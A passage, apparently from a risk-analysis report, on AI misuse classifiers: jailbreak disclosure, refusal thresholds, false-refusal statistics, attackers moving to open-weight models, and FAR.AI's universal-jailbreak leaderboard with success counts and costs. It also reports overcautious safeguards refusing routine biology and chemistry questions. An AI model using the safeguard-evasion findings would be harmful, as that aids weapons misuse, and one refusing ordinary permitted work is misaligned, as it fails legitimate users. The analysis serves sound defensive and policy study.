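A developer can't start a repair until it hears about the failure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer researchers a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. To report one involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a researcher has to be accepted onto a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement with no end date. The agreements don't clearly allow participants to warn other developers, so a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may get fixed in only one of them.

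Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. This was equivalent to reporting a failed proof test to a plant's operator, but he received only an automated reply and, as far as he could tell, nobody started work on a fix.

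Developers also grade the severity of reports themselves, often using unpublished rubrics. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have reason to grade low. Liability may add to that incentive, because a written record of a known danger could help someone who later sues.

Some secrecy is necessary until the fix is ready, which software security handles with a temporary embargo. Since 1988, CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute, has collected vulnerability reports, arranged fixes with affected companies and published advisories afterwards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks. In July 2026, researchers at several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that passes reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, but it depends on developers choosing to take part.

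Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 already follows much of this model. The programme pays nothing, but anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement, publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. Anthropic has also promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, and says it will begin deploying mitigations for the most severe class of jailbreaks as soon as it confirms the severity.

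Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that the clearinghouse publish how often jailbreaks occur in each model, how severe they are and how long they take to fix. With those statistics, an outside analyst could replace the invented 91 and 14 days with real figures. But the time to fix would be counted from the report, and an attacker may have been using the jailbreak for weeks by then. Unreported jailbreaks would not appear in the statistics.

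## False refusals and the choice of threshold

The quickest way to raise a classifier's credit is to lower its threshold, so that it also blocks exchanges it scores as less suspicious. Engineers can do this in minutes, without retraining. But a lower threshold also blocks more legitimate requests, and the people who make those requests have no say in where it is set.

### One threshold, two error rates

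Some harmless exchanges score higher than some harmful ones, so no threshold separates them completely. As an invented example, suppose that harmless exchanges have scores on a bell curve centred on 0, and harmful ones on a bell curve centred on 4.935, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the threshold is t, then

false-refusal rate = 1 − Φ(t)

miss rate = Φ(t − 4.935)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

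| Threshold | Harmless exchanges refused | Harmful exchanges missed | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 11% | 9 |
| 3.29 | 0.05% | 5% | 20 |
| 2.67 | 0.38% | 1.2% | 85 |
| 2.11 | 1.74% | 0.24% | 420 |

The classifier is the same in every row. If it refused 44% of harmless exchanges, the formula would give a credit of over a million. That credit is not believable, because attackers look for harmful text with unusually low scores, and a bell curve greatly underestimates how common such text is.

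An analyst can't apply a credit measured at a strict threshold to a more lenient one. The reverse is safe if nothing else changes, because the stricter threshold blocks everything the lenient one does and more.

Sharma and colleagues set limits on false refusals before choosing the thresholds of their chemical-weapons classifiers. They allowed the system to refuse at most an extra 0.5% of longer conversations and at most 5% of single questions from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They also allowed at most an extra 5% of refusals on OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal.

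When a developer starts from a limit on refusals, that limit determines the PFD, which may not be low enough. LOPA works in the opposite direction. It derives the required PFD from the tolerable accident frequency, and the company pays for whatever achieves it.

### Spurious trips

Plant engineers call an unnecessary shutdown a spurious trip. It stops production, and restarting the plant has its own dangers. If a shutdown system trips too often, operators stop trusting it and may bypass it, and a bypassed system has a PFD of 1.

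Users can't bypass a hosted classifier in this way, so the pressure falls on the developer, who can loosen the classifier for everyone or exempt particular groups. Even a tiny false-refusal rate can produce many complaints. On a service with ten million conversations a day (an invented figure), a rate of 0.05% means 5,000 false refusals a day.

The standard calls a spurious trip a "safe failure", a term that also fits false refusals less well. A security team that can't get help with a software flaw may take longer to fix it, and a doctor who is refused an answer about a poison may lose time. These harms don't change the classifier's credit, but a risk account that omits them makes a strict threshold look harmless.

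### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose that one conversation in a million is malicious and that a classifier detects 95% of malicious conversations. Suppose also that it flags 0.05% of all traffic, the rate in Anthropic's shadow deployment. In a million conversations it raises 500 flags, and on average 0.95 of them is correct:

P(malicious, given a flag) = (0.95 × 0.000001) / 0.0005 = 0.0019

That is about one flag in 526. If one conversation in 10,000 were malicious instead, almost one flag in five would be correct. Nobody has published the true share of malicious conversations, and it may well differ between biology and cybersecurity.

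The credit is 20 in both cases, because it depends only on the 5% of malicious conversations that the classifier misses. A classifier can therefore prevent most of the harm even if nearly all of its flags are false. The base rate does affect how much a developer can reasonably do in response to a single flag. Refusing 525 innocent people one answer each is a small imposition, but banning them all to stop one attacker would be hard to defend. A human reviewer would have to read over 500 flagged conversations, on average, to find a malicious one.

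The low base rate also limits what a developer can learn from ordinary traffic. With a shadow deployment, the developer can measure the flag rate very precisely but can learn almost nothing about the miss rate if a million conversations contain only one real attempt.

### Which rate belongs to which system

Anthropic's published rates differ by a factor of more than a thousand, and they come from different systems.

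| System | Traffic refused or flagged |
|---|---|
| Prototype in the first bounty | About 44% |
| Improved version of the prototype | About 1.74% |
| Chemical-weapons classifiers (2025) | 0.38 percentage points more than without them |
| Separate input and output classifiers (2026 comparison) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by classifier (shadow deployment) | 0.050% |

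The clean result of the first bounty applies to the prototype in the top row, which was too strict for a commercial service. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the bounty prompts against the improved version, fewer attacks succeeded than against the prototype, which suggests that better training made up for the more lenient setting. But the participants had designed those prompts to beat the prototype, and Sharma and colleagues caution that nobody had targeted the new version. An analyst who credited the new version with the bounty's result would be relying on a test of the prototype.

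The 0.38 figure represents about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, so the true value could be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.6 from sampling error alone. These classifiers covered only chemical weapons, whereas the systems in the last four rows also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the final system's 0.05% flag rate was about a third lower than the 0.073% for their version of the older design. This is a smaller improvement than the drop from 0.38%, which they present as large. The final system also flagged about a third more traffic than the exchange classifier did. The systems guarded different Claude models, so some of these differences may come from the users.

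Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds so that the older design and the exchange classifier each refused 0.1% of WildChat. On Anthropic's own traffic, one refused almost twice as much as the other. A developer can choose the false-refusal rate on a test set, but the rate in use also depends on who the users are and what they ask.

### Biologists, chemists and security researchers

Most users never ask about a restricted subject, so the false refusal rate averaged over all traffic can be low even when the rate for those who do is high. Suppose, as an illustration, that one conversation in a thousand is about advanced biology and that every false flag falls on one of those conversations. An average rate of 0.05% would then mean that the classifier refuses half of the advanced biology conversations.

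The best figures by field are for chemistry. On the chemical-weapons classifiers, Sharma and colleagues report the following false-refusal rates:

| Requests | False refusals by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Chemistry questions in MMLU, an exam-style benchmark | 1.50% |
| Chemistry-related WildChat conversations | 3.4%, beyond the 3.6% that Claude itself refused |
| Graduate-level chemistry questions in GPQA | 26.05% |

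The GPQA rate is almost 70 times the average increase on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues attribute it to the classifiers' limited understanding of difficult chemistry. They found that larger classifiers generally refused fewer of these questions at equal robustness, so the rate may fall as models improve. Activation probes could raise it. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the external classifiers did, and the final system gives the probe's score slightly more weight than that of the classifier paired with it.

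False refusals of specialists also make repeated flags hard to interpret. Suppose one user in a million is malicious. If false flags fell on users at random, each flag would multiply the odds that a user is malicious by about 1,900 (0.95 divided by 0.0005), and a user flagged in two conversations out of two would have a 78% chance of being malicious. For a chemist whose questions trigger the classifier 26% of the time, each flag multiplies the odds by less than 4, so the probability after two flags is still only about one in 75,000. A system that bans accounts after a fixed number of flags will therefore tend to ban chemists.

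The evidence of false refusals in biology is mostly complaints. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic admitted that its safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* describes screenshots that users posted when the model returned in July, showing flagged questions about mitochondria and how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. Derya Unutmaz, MD, posted a refused request for the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. The notice users received called the safeguards "intentionally broad" and warned that they might flag routine work.

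These questions are so elementary that the screenshots show where the boundary was, though they are a poor basis for estimating a refusal rate, since few people post the answers they did receive. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist complained that the launch safeguards blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The biologist also thought a history of interest in biology could plausibly lead to refusals on every subject. That would be possible if a classifier reads stored memory along with the prompt, as Anthropic's do on Opus 5, but the biologist gives no measurements.

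If the launch classifier triggered on nearly every biology question, Anthropic's August rewrite, which cut triggers by 85%, would still trigger on roughly one in seven. The remaining cases mostly affect professionals. According to The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* (2026), requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so researchers can't yet use Fable 5 for professional work or drug development. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* quotes Anthropic as also expecting false positives to remain on very low-risk requests inside the classifier's safety margin.

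Security researchers have even less information. Anthropic reports 60% fewer false positives for Fable 5.1 but hasn't published the baseline rate, so the new rate is unknown too. GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as the earlier safeguards did, with added friction for benign users. The increase could come from stricter thresholds, wider rules or better detection, and OpenAI doesn't explain how much each contributed. If "potentially harmful" meant only genuine misuse, and the amount of misuse had stayed the same, the earlier safeguards could have caught at most about 10% of it. The term more probably covers a lot of dual-use work, including some by defenders.

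### Scoring refusals and robustness together

A classifier that blocks everything catches all misuse, so a detection rate means little without a false-refusal rate. OpenAI publishes detection rates for GPT-5.6's monitoring system but no false-refusal rate.

It does give both kinds of error for the models' own refusals in biology, before any classifier acts.

| Model | Benign prompts refused | Unsafe answers to severe prompts |
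|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.2% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.4% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.1% | 5.7% |

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, unsafe answers fell and false refusals doubled, much as if OpenAI had lowered a refusal threshold. Sol does better than GPT-5.2 on both measures, which changing a threshold could not achieve. It refuses far less benign work than GPT-5.5, though OpenAI acknowledges a slight safety regression from that model.

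SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Sol's safeguards after the model's limited release in June. Its BioTIER test contains benign, dual-use and high-risk prompts. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts correctly but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, whereas the top-performing models refuse over 90%. On the high-risk prompts, Sol's safeguards would get a credit of about 3 and the best systems at least 10. The summary doesn't give the share of safe prompts that the best systems refuse, so it's unclear whether they are better at telling high-risk prompts from safe ones or just refuse more of both.

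Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each of 500 adversarial prompts with a benign one on a similar topic. Three language models grade every answer against four to seven yes-or-no questions written by experts, and the risk score is the average percentage of harmful items present in the answers.

| Model | Risk score | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1% |
| o3 | 16.0 | 7.4% |
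| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.8 | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.4 | 13.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.4 | 0.5% |

For four of the five models, lower risk comes with more refusals. Claude 3.5 Haiku has both higher risk and more refusals than o3, so refusing more doesn't by itself make a model safer. Scale AI last updated the ranking in September 2025, and all of these models are now old. The scores describe each model as a whole, so they can't be used to derive a PFD for a classifier, but the paired design is the right one for crediting a classifier at a stated threshold.

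### Routing to a weaker model

Developers have tried to reduce the harm from false refusals while keeping the strict threshold. Anthropic does this by sending flagged requests to a weaker model. A biologist is better off with an answer from Opus 5 than with no answer, although The Next Web reports that some users' sessions stopped partway through a task.

The attacker also loses less. Let m be the classifier's miss rate, and let r be the attacker's chance of success with the weaker model as a share of his chance with the stronger one. Then

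credit = 1 / [m + (1 − m) r]

| Value of r | Credit if m = 5% | Credit if m = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the same as blocking) | 20 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 17 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The credit can't exceed 1/r, however good the classifier is. Suppose that users would tolerate a threshold strict enough for a 1% miss rate if the system routed flagged requests to a weaker model, but only a looser one, with a 5% miss rate, if it blocked them. Routing would then earn more credit than blocking only if r were below about 0.04. An r that low seems unlikely for most cybersecurity tasks if the weaker model was released only a few months before the flagship. It is more plausible for tasks that the weaker model can hardly do.

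The choice of fallback involves the same trade-off. When Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as the fallback for biology, legitimate users got better answers, and r presumably rose.

OpenAI lets users decide whether to retry a blocked prompt on a lower-capability model in ChatGPT or Codex. The topical classifier and safety reasoner still screen retries sent to Terra or Luna, so the second model may refuse too. An analyst would also need that model's miss rate.

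### Cascades and better rules

A cascade reduces false refusals by refusing only when a second stage agrees with the first. If Anthropic's probe had refused the 5.5% of traffic that it escalated in the shadow deployment, the refusal rate would have been 110 times as high. But the cascade misses anything that either stage misses, so its credit applies only to a particular pair of settings. A developer who raises the first threshold to save computation changes the PFD, even if the refusal rate hardly changes.

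Clearer rules can improve both error rates. Sharma and colleagues made their classifiers more than 40% more robust by adding training examples from the list of permitted content to those from the restricted list. Examples of harmless chemistry helped the classifiers give such content lower scores, which allowed a stricter threshold within the same limits on refusals. A rewrite of the rules like Anthropic's in August could have the same effect, but it could also exempt something an attacker needs, so the new classifier requires a new test before anyone credits it.

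### Exemptions for vetted users

OpenAI runs separate access programmes for biology and cybersecurity. Vetted organisations can join Trusted Access for Biology Research, while Trusted Access for Cyber is also open to individuals who verify their identity. Members get help with some dual-use work that the public safeguards would block, but OpenAI still monitors them and blocks the highest-risk requests. Anthropic set up a biology access programme for Fable 5.1 in partnership with the US government.

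These programmes can lower the overall credit even if few attackers get in. Suppose that 1% of attackers obtain an exemption and that the classifier then does nothing to stop them. With a miss rate of 5% for everyone else,

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0595

and the credit falls from 20 to 17. If the classifier missed only 1%, the credit would fall from 100 to 50. The better the classifier, the more the total depends on the vetting. This calculation is too pessimistic for the requests that OpenAI blocks even for members, and too optimistic if the attackers who pass the vetting are also the most capable ones.

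Exemptions may also make the public classifier's flags more likely to be correct. If vetted specialists had been responsible for 90% of the 500 flags per million conversations in the earlier example, exempting them would leave about 50 flags, and one in 53 would be correct instead of one in 526. A developer could then set a stricter threshold for everyone else. This would cause more false refusals for specialists who can't get an exemption, such as a student or an independent biologist with no organisation to apply on their behalf.

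## Users and attackers who move to other models

A biologist who can't get an exemption can take a refused question to another company's model. An attacker can do the same, and if the other model helps him, the classifier has lowered misuse of one product without preventing the harm. The movement of blocked users to other models is called displacement.

A developer's bounties and tests measure only the product credit, which is how much the classifier lowers harm on the developer's own product. A government that wants to know how much safer the public is needs the overall credit, which is the factor by which the classifier lowers harm in the world. Attackers who move to other models directly reduce the overall credit. Legitimate users who leave after false refusals don't change either credit at first, but their work moves to where the developer can't monitor it.

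### The risk that remains

Let q be the share of blocked attackers who switch to another model. Let s be their chance of success there, as a share of the chance they would have had with the guarded model if it had no classifier. Then

remaining risk = PFD + (1 − PFD) × q × s

The first term covers attackers who get past the classifier, and the second covers those who are blocked, switch and succeed elsewhere. Suppose, as an illustration, that the PFD is 0.01, half the blocked attackers switch, and those who do are a fifth as likely to succeed:

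0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.109

The product credit is 100, but the overall credit is only about 9. The overall credit follows the formula for routing to a weaker model, with q × s in place of r, but here the attacker chooses the fallback. It therefore cannot exceed 1/(q × s), which is 10 in this example. Improving the classifier tenfold, to a PFD of 0.001, would raise the overall credit only from 9.2 to 9.9, while halving s would raise it to 17.

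An analyst has to estimate s for the attackers who switch. Suppose half the attackers are skilled and half are novices. Of the skilled attackers, 90% switch, with an s of 0.4. Of the novices, 10% switch, with an s of zero. The average q is still 0.5 and the average s is still 0.2, but most of the attackers who switch can use the alternative. The average of q × s is therefore 0.18 instead of 0.1, and the overall credit falls to 5.3.

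### How far open-weight models lag

An attacker can move to another hosted service with weaker safeguards or to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Open-weight models matter most in the long run, and the value of s depends partly on how far they trail the best closed models.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. On its index, which combines many benchmarks, the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, gives a lag of around three months for October 2025.

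Some estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones are specific to cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The model performed about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On simulated network attacks it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, though AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it had fewer of these tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matched the model's cyber abilities to those of a closed model from February 2026 and its overall abilities to those of one from December 2025. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* used Epoch AI's cyber index to assess the later GLM-5.3. The newest general figure is from Raschka's *How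 Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which compared dates on another composite index.

| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
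| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

The sources use different tests, so the table can't show whether the gap is growing. But AISI had earlier measured a gap of 6 to 10 months on models from 2025, which suggests that the gap in cyber had narrowed by the summer.

The lag also depends on the measurement date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later, because no better open-weight model had appeared. Measuring on release day therefore gives the shortest lag. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but warns that badly configured hosting services may make open models look worse on private tests than they are.

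### From a lag in months to a value of s

The value of s depends on what help an attacker needs, so the lag in months between open-weight and closed models is not enough to determine it. However long that lag is, s is close to 1 if last year's models could give the help he needs, but it may be close to zero if he needs an ability that only the newest closed model has.

Test results on a particular task are more useful. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3, an open-weight model, with the leading closed models. The closed models' system-level safeguards were switched off, which suits this purpose because s is defined relative to an unguarded model. On 41 exploit-development tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, full control over what the target runs. The leading closed models achieved it on 20 tasks on average. By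 the rule of three, zero in 41 is consistent with a rate of up to about 7%, so s for this outcome could be anything from zero to about 0.14.

In the same assessment, the value of s for the 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network depends heavily on how success is measured. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts and the best closed model in seven of ten, which makes s about 0.14. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and the best closed model 28.5, which would make s 0.6. With a PFD of 0.01 and a q of 0.5, the overall credit is 12 based on finished attacks and 3 based on average steps. Finished attacks are the better measure if only the last step does damage, but one success in ten attempts is weak evidence.

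Retries raise s further. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance, an attacker who could try ten times would succeed at least once 65% of the time, nearly as often as the best closed model does in one attempt. But the simulation had no defenders, who might notice the failed attempts on a real network. Price is little obstacle. AISI put the cost of a long run on its simulated networks at roughly $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro was also the weakest of the three.

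An estimate of s also goes out of date quickly. Two months after the Kimi K3 assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that an open-weight model could now build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April because of that ability. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Epoch AI reported something similar in October. GLM-5.3 built working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet shipped.

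### Safeguards on downloaded models

s would be lower if the alternative had good safeguards of its own. Z.ai told Baptista and Chen, who reported on the launch, that it had added systems to GLM-5.3 that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. These systems can protect Z.ai's own service. But once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can make them run a classifier, and the developer can't monitor them, ban them or withdraw the model. AISI adds that the refusal training that remains in the model is often easy to reverse.

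Even without such changes, the built-in refusals are uneven. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten exploit-development tasks. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, but the same attacks failed against guarded Claude models. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a frontier open-weight model, whereas a determined expert needs weeks to break the best closed ones, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes on an interview with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave.

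An analyst should assume that the alternative model's safeguards have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) close to 1 for an attacker who runs the model himself. But Kimi K3 is too large to run on local hardware, so most attackers would have to rent access from a hosting company, which could in principle screen requests.

### Who actually switches

The evaluations provide almost no evidence about q because they test models, not attackers. When a blocked attacker stops sending prompts, the developer can't tell whether he gave up, went to another model or opened a new account. If he opened a new account, he hasn't been displaced. Gleave thinks account bans are weak because resellers make it cheap to come back. An analyst should count returns through new accounts in the product's own PFD, as further attempts in the same campaign.

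The clearest case of switching after a refusal involves a defender. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, a Japanese technology news article, Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help during the attack, but their safeguards refused, and it used one of Z.ai's GLM models instead. This shows that a false refusal can drive away a skilled customer at a bad moment, but not how often that happens.

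Market figures are larger but harder to interpret. The same article cites an estimate that Chinese models' share of the tokens companies use through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. Lower prices could explain much of this rise, and OpenRouter's customers can already switch models easily. That week also came just after Fable 5 was suspended. The South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* describes the opportunity this gave Chinese rivals, but Fable 5's users had lost the whole model, which is a much stronger reason to leave than an occasional refusal.

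A developer could measure the flow of legitimate users fairly well by comparing how often users come back after a false refusal with how often similar users come back after an ordinary answer. For attackers, the best evidence would probably come from criminal investigations in which police recover records from several services. Until somebody publishes such figures, any q in a risk account, including the 0.5 used here, is a guess.

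### Displacement in criminology

Criminologists have studied a similar problem for decades, because critics of locks, cameras and better street lighting often objected that thieves would go elsewhere. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder. They found displacement in 26% of 574 observations. In 27% they found the opposite, a diffusion of benefits, in which crime also fell in places or categories that the measure did not cover. In the 13 studies with enough data to compare the size of the effects, when crime moved to other places, the increase there tended to be smaller than the original reduction. Bowers and colleagues (2011) later reviewed policing in small areas and also found that displacement was far from inevitable.

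These results are a good reason not to assume that q is 1. But an analyst can't use 26% as q, because it is the share of observations in which researchers saw any displacement, not the share of offenders who moved.

The comparison is also weakest for the most serious misuse. A burglar who moves to another district has to learn new streets, but a person can paste the same question into another chatbot in seconds. Many of the crimes in these studies were opportunistic, and somebody who has spent months on a weapon is unlikely to give up after one refusal. Researchers could also look for displaced crime in neighbouring areas, but misuse that moves to a privately run model leaves no record for them to count. Casual misuse, such as a teenager's curiosity about malware, probably resembles the crimes in the review more closely. There may even be some diffusion of benefits, if people who meet one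 refusal assume that every model will refuse.

### Whether displacement cancels the credit

Some security specialists think the guarded models are no longer the main concern. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe describes a criminal economy with its own brokers and payment systems, which privately run AI agents could speed up at many points at once. Gleave expects that if every American developer adopted the best safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models. On this view, q and s are both high and rising for serious attackers, and a product credit of 100 is weak evidence of anyone's safety.

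The other side can point to the delay. AISI calls the lag a preparation time for defenders, and Anthropic says that its trusted partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar. Suppose that an open-weight model matches a new ability after four months, and that half the blocked attackers then switch with an s of 1. The overall credit is 100 for four months and about 2 afterwards. Averaging the remaining risk over the first year gives a credit of 2.9, or 4.6 if the lag is seven months. (Averaging the credits themselves would give a misleading 35 in the first case.)

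These averages assume that an attack blocked in the early months never happens. If the attacker waits instead, the delay helps only to the extent that defenders use it to prepare. Gleave mentions that some hospitals take more than a year to install security fixes, so a lead of four to seven months won't protect them. He also points out that developers can rewrite software to remove whole classes of weakness, but we can't rewrite the human genome that way, so delay probably helps less in biology.

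A developer can argue that it answers only for its own product, and the arithmetic supports this better than one might expect. In the first example, for every success that attackers would have with the unguarded product, they would have 0.1 if the product didn't exist and they all had to look elsewhere in the same way. The unguarded product therefore adds 0.9. With the classifier, the total is 0.109 and the product adds 0.009, which is a hundredth of 0.9. In general,

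1 − [PFD + (1 − PFD)qs] = (1 − PFD)(1 − qs)

so the classifier removes a share 1 − PFD of the harm the product adds, whatever q and s are. The product credit of 100 is right for judging what one company's release does to the world. The overall credit of 9 is right for judging how much danger is left, most of which that company's classifier can't reach.

Displacement also makes credits depend on what other companies do. Suppose two companies offer equally capable products, and every attacker blocked by one tries the other. If only one company adds a classifier with a PFD of 0.01, the overall credit is 1, because everyone it blocks succeeds with the other product. If the second company adds one too, and the two classifiers' misses are independent, the remaining risk is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 and the credit rises to about 50. An unguarded open-weight model of the same ability would bring the credit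 back to 1.

### Monitoring lost when users leave

The developer of a hosted model may notice an attacker even when the classifier misses him. Gleave's examples include a hacker whom Google detected and disrupted after he had used AI to develop an exploit for an unknown vulnerability. If such an attacker moves to a privately run model after his first refusal, the developer loses the later prompts that might have revealed his project. The formula doesn't account for this loss. An attacker whom the developer would probably have caught may be more likely to succeed with a weaker model that nobody monitors, in which case s is greater than 1.

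Losing legitimate users has subtler effects. If a company's biologists all use a private model, no outside party is left who might notice one of them misusing it. The company's security staff may also end up with weaker tools. People in the industry disagree about how much this matters. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that the open systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in the same article, calls that overstated, because a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

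When users leave, they also distort the developer's statistics. If half the biologists in the earlier illustration leave, the false-refusal rate over all traffic falls from 0.05% to 0.025%, even though the classifier hasn't changed. A developer who took this as an improvement might conclude that users would tolerate a stricter threshold, then set one and drive away more of the remaining biologists.

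## Independent checks of developers' claims

Most of the failure rates an analyst could put in a risk account come from the companies that sell the models. Plant engineers do not rely on designers alone to assess their own safety systems. Under the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, a functional safety assessment team must include at least one senior, competent person who did not work on the design. Before the plant handles anything dangerous, the team must confirm that the hazard analysis is complete, that the safety system matches its specification and that the owner has a procedure for design changes. IEC 61508 requires more independence at higher safety integrity levels. A different person may be enough to assess a level 1 function, but level 4 requires an assessor from a separate organisation.

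To do the same for a misuse classifier, an outsider would need:

- access to the system, ideally including what the classifiers decided about each prompt
- enough time and money to attack as hard as the attackers in the scenario would
- the rules for grading answers, or the freedom to write new ones
- the configuration that users actually get, including after a fix
- permission to publish the result, even if it is bad

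The main public tests each had some of these and lacked others, which explains much of the disagreement between them.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, attacked the flagship models of four developers in the same way, through interfaces available to any paying customer (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The researchers started from 67 jailbreaking techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. These combine into more than 100 million possible attacks, so the researchers sampled 1,000 combinations at random and had an experienced red-teamer choose another 500. They fixed every attack in advance and changed none in response to a refusal.

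The test had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each combination started with 8 requests per domain, moved to 24 if it succeeded on at least half, and moved to all 72 if it again succeeded on at least half. It counted as universal in a domain if it succeeded on at least 75% of that domain's 72 requests.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost to find one by random search |
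|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, so a similarly experienced attacker could expect to need only one or two tries. An analyst should give Grok's safeguards almost no credit against such an attacker, except perhaps in biology, where neither kind of search found a universal jailbreak.

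The biology result may partly reflect the grading. An automatic grader decided whether each answer was harmful, and the researchers checked it against human labels on 600 answers. It rarely raised false alarms, but it missed 23.6% of the answers that people judged to be jailbroken, and 33% of those in biology. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only 67% and not count as universal. The misses can't have been that uniform, because ten expert-guided attacks reached 75% in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, a developer shouldn't claim much credit in biology from this test alone.

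Grading errors probably don't explain the zeros for the two strongest models. The human checkers also reviewed 200 randomly chosen answers from those models' predecessors, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second review found none that were jailbroken. F5 (2026), a security company that runs its own tests, also ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in August.

FAR.AI used the same attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets version 1.0 if no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks can reliably get usable help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. A pass is weak evidence of security because the standard leaves out whole families of attack, but a failure is much stronger evidence of poor security because at least two competitors already withstand the same attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes that governments make the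 standard a condition of procurement. An analyst could similarly require a pass before giving any credit in a risk account, but would need other evidence to choose between a credit of 10 and a credit of 100.

### What a jailbreak costs

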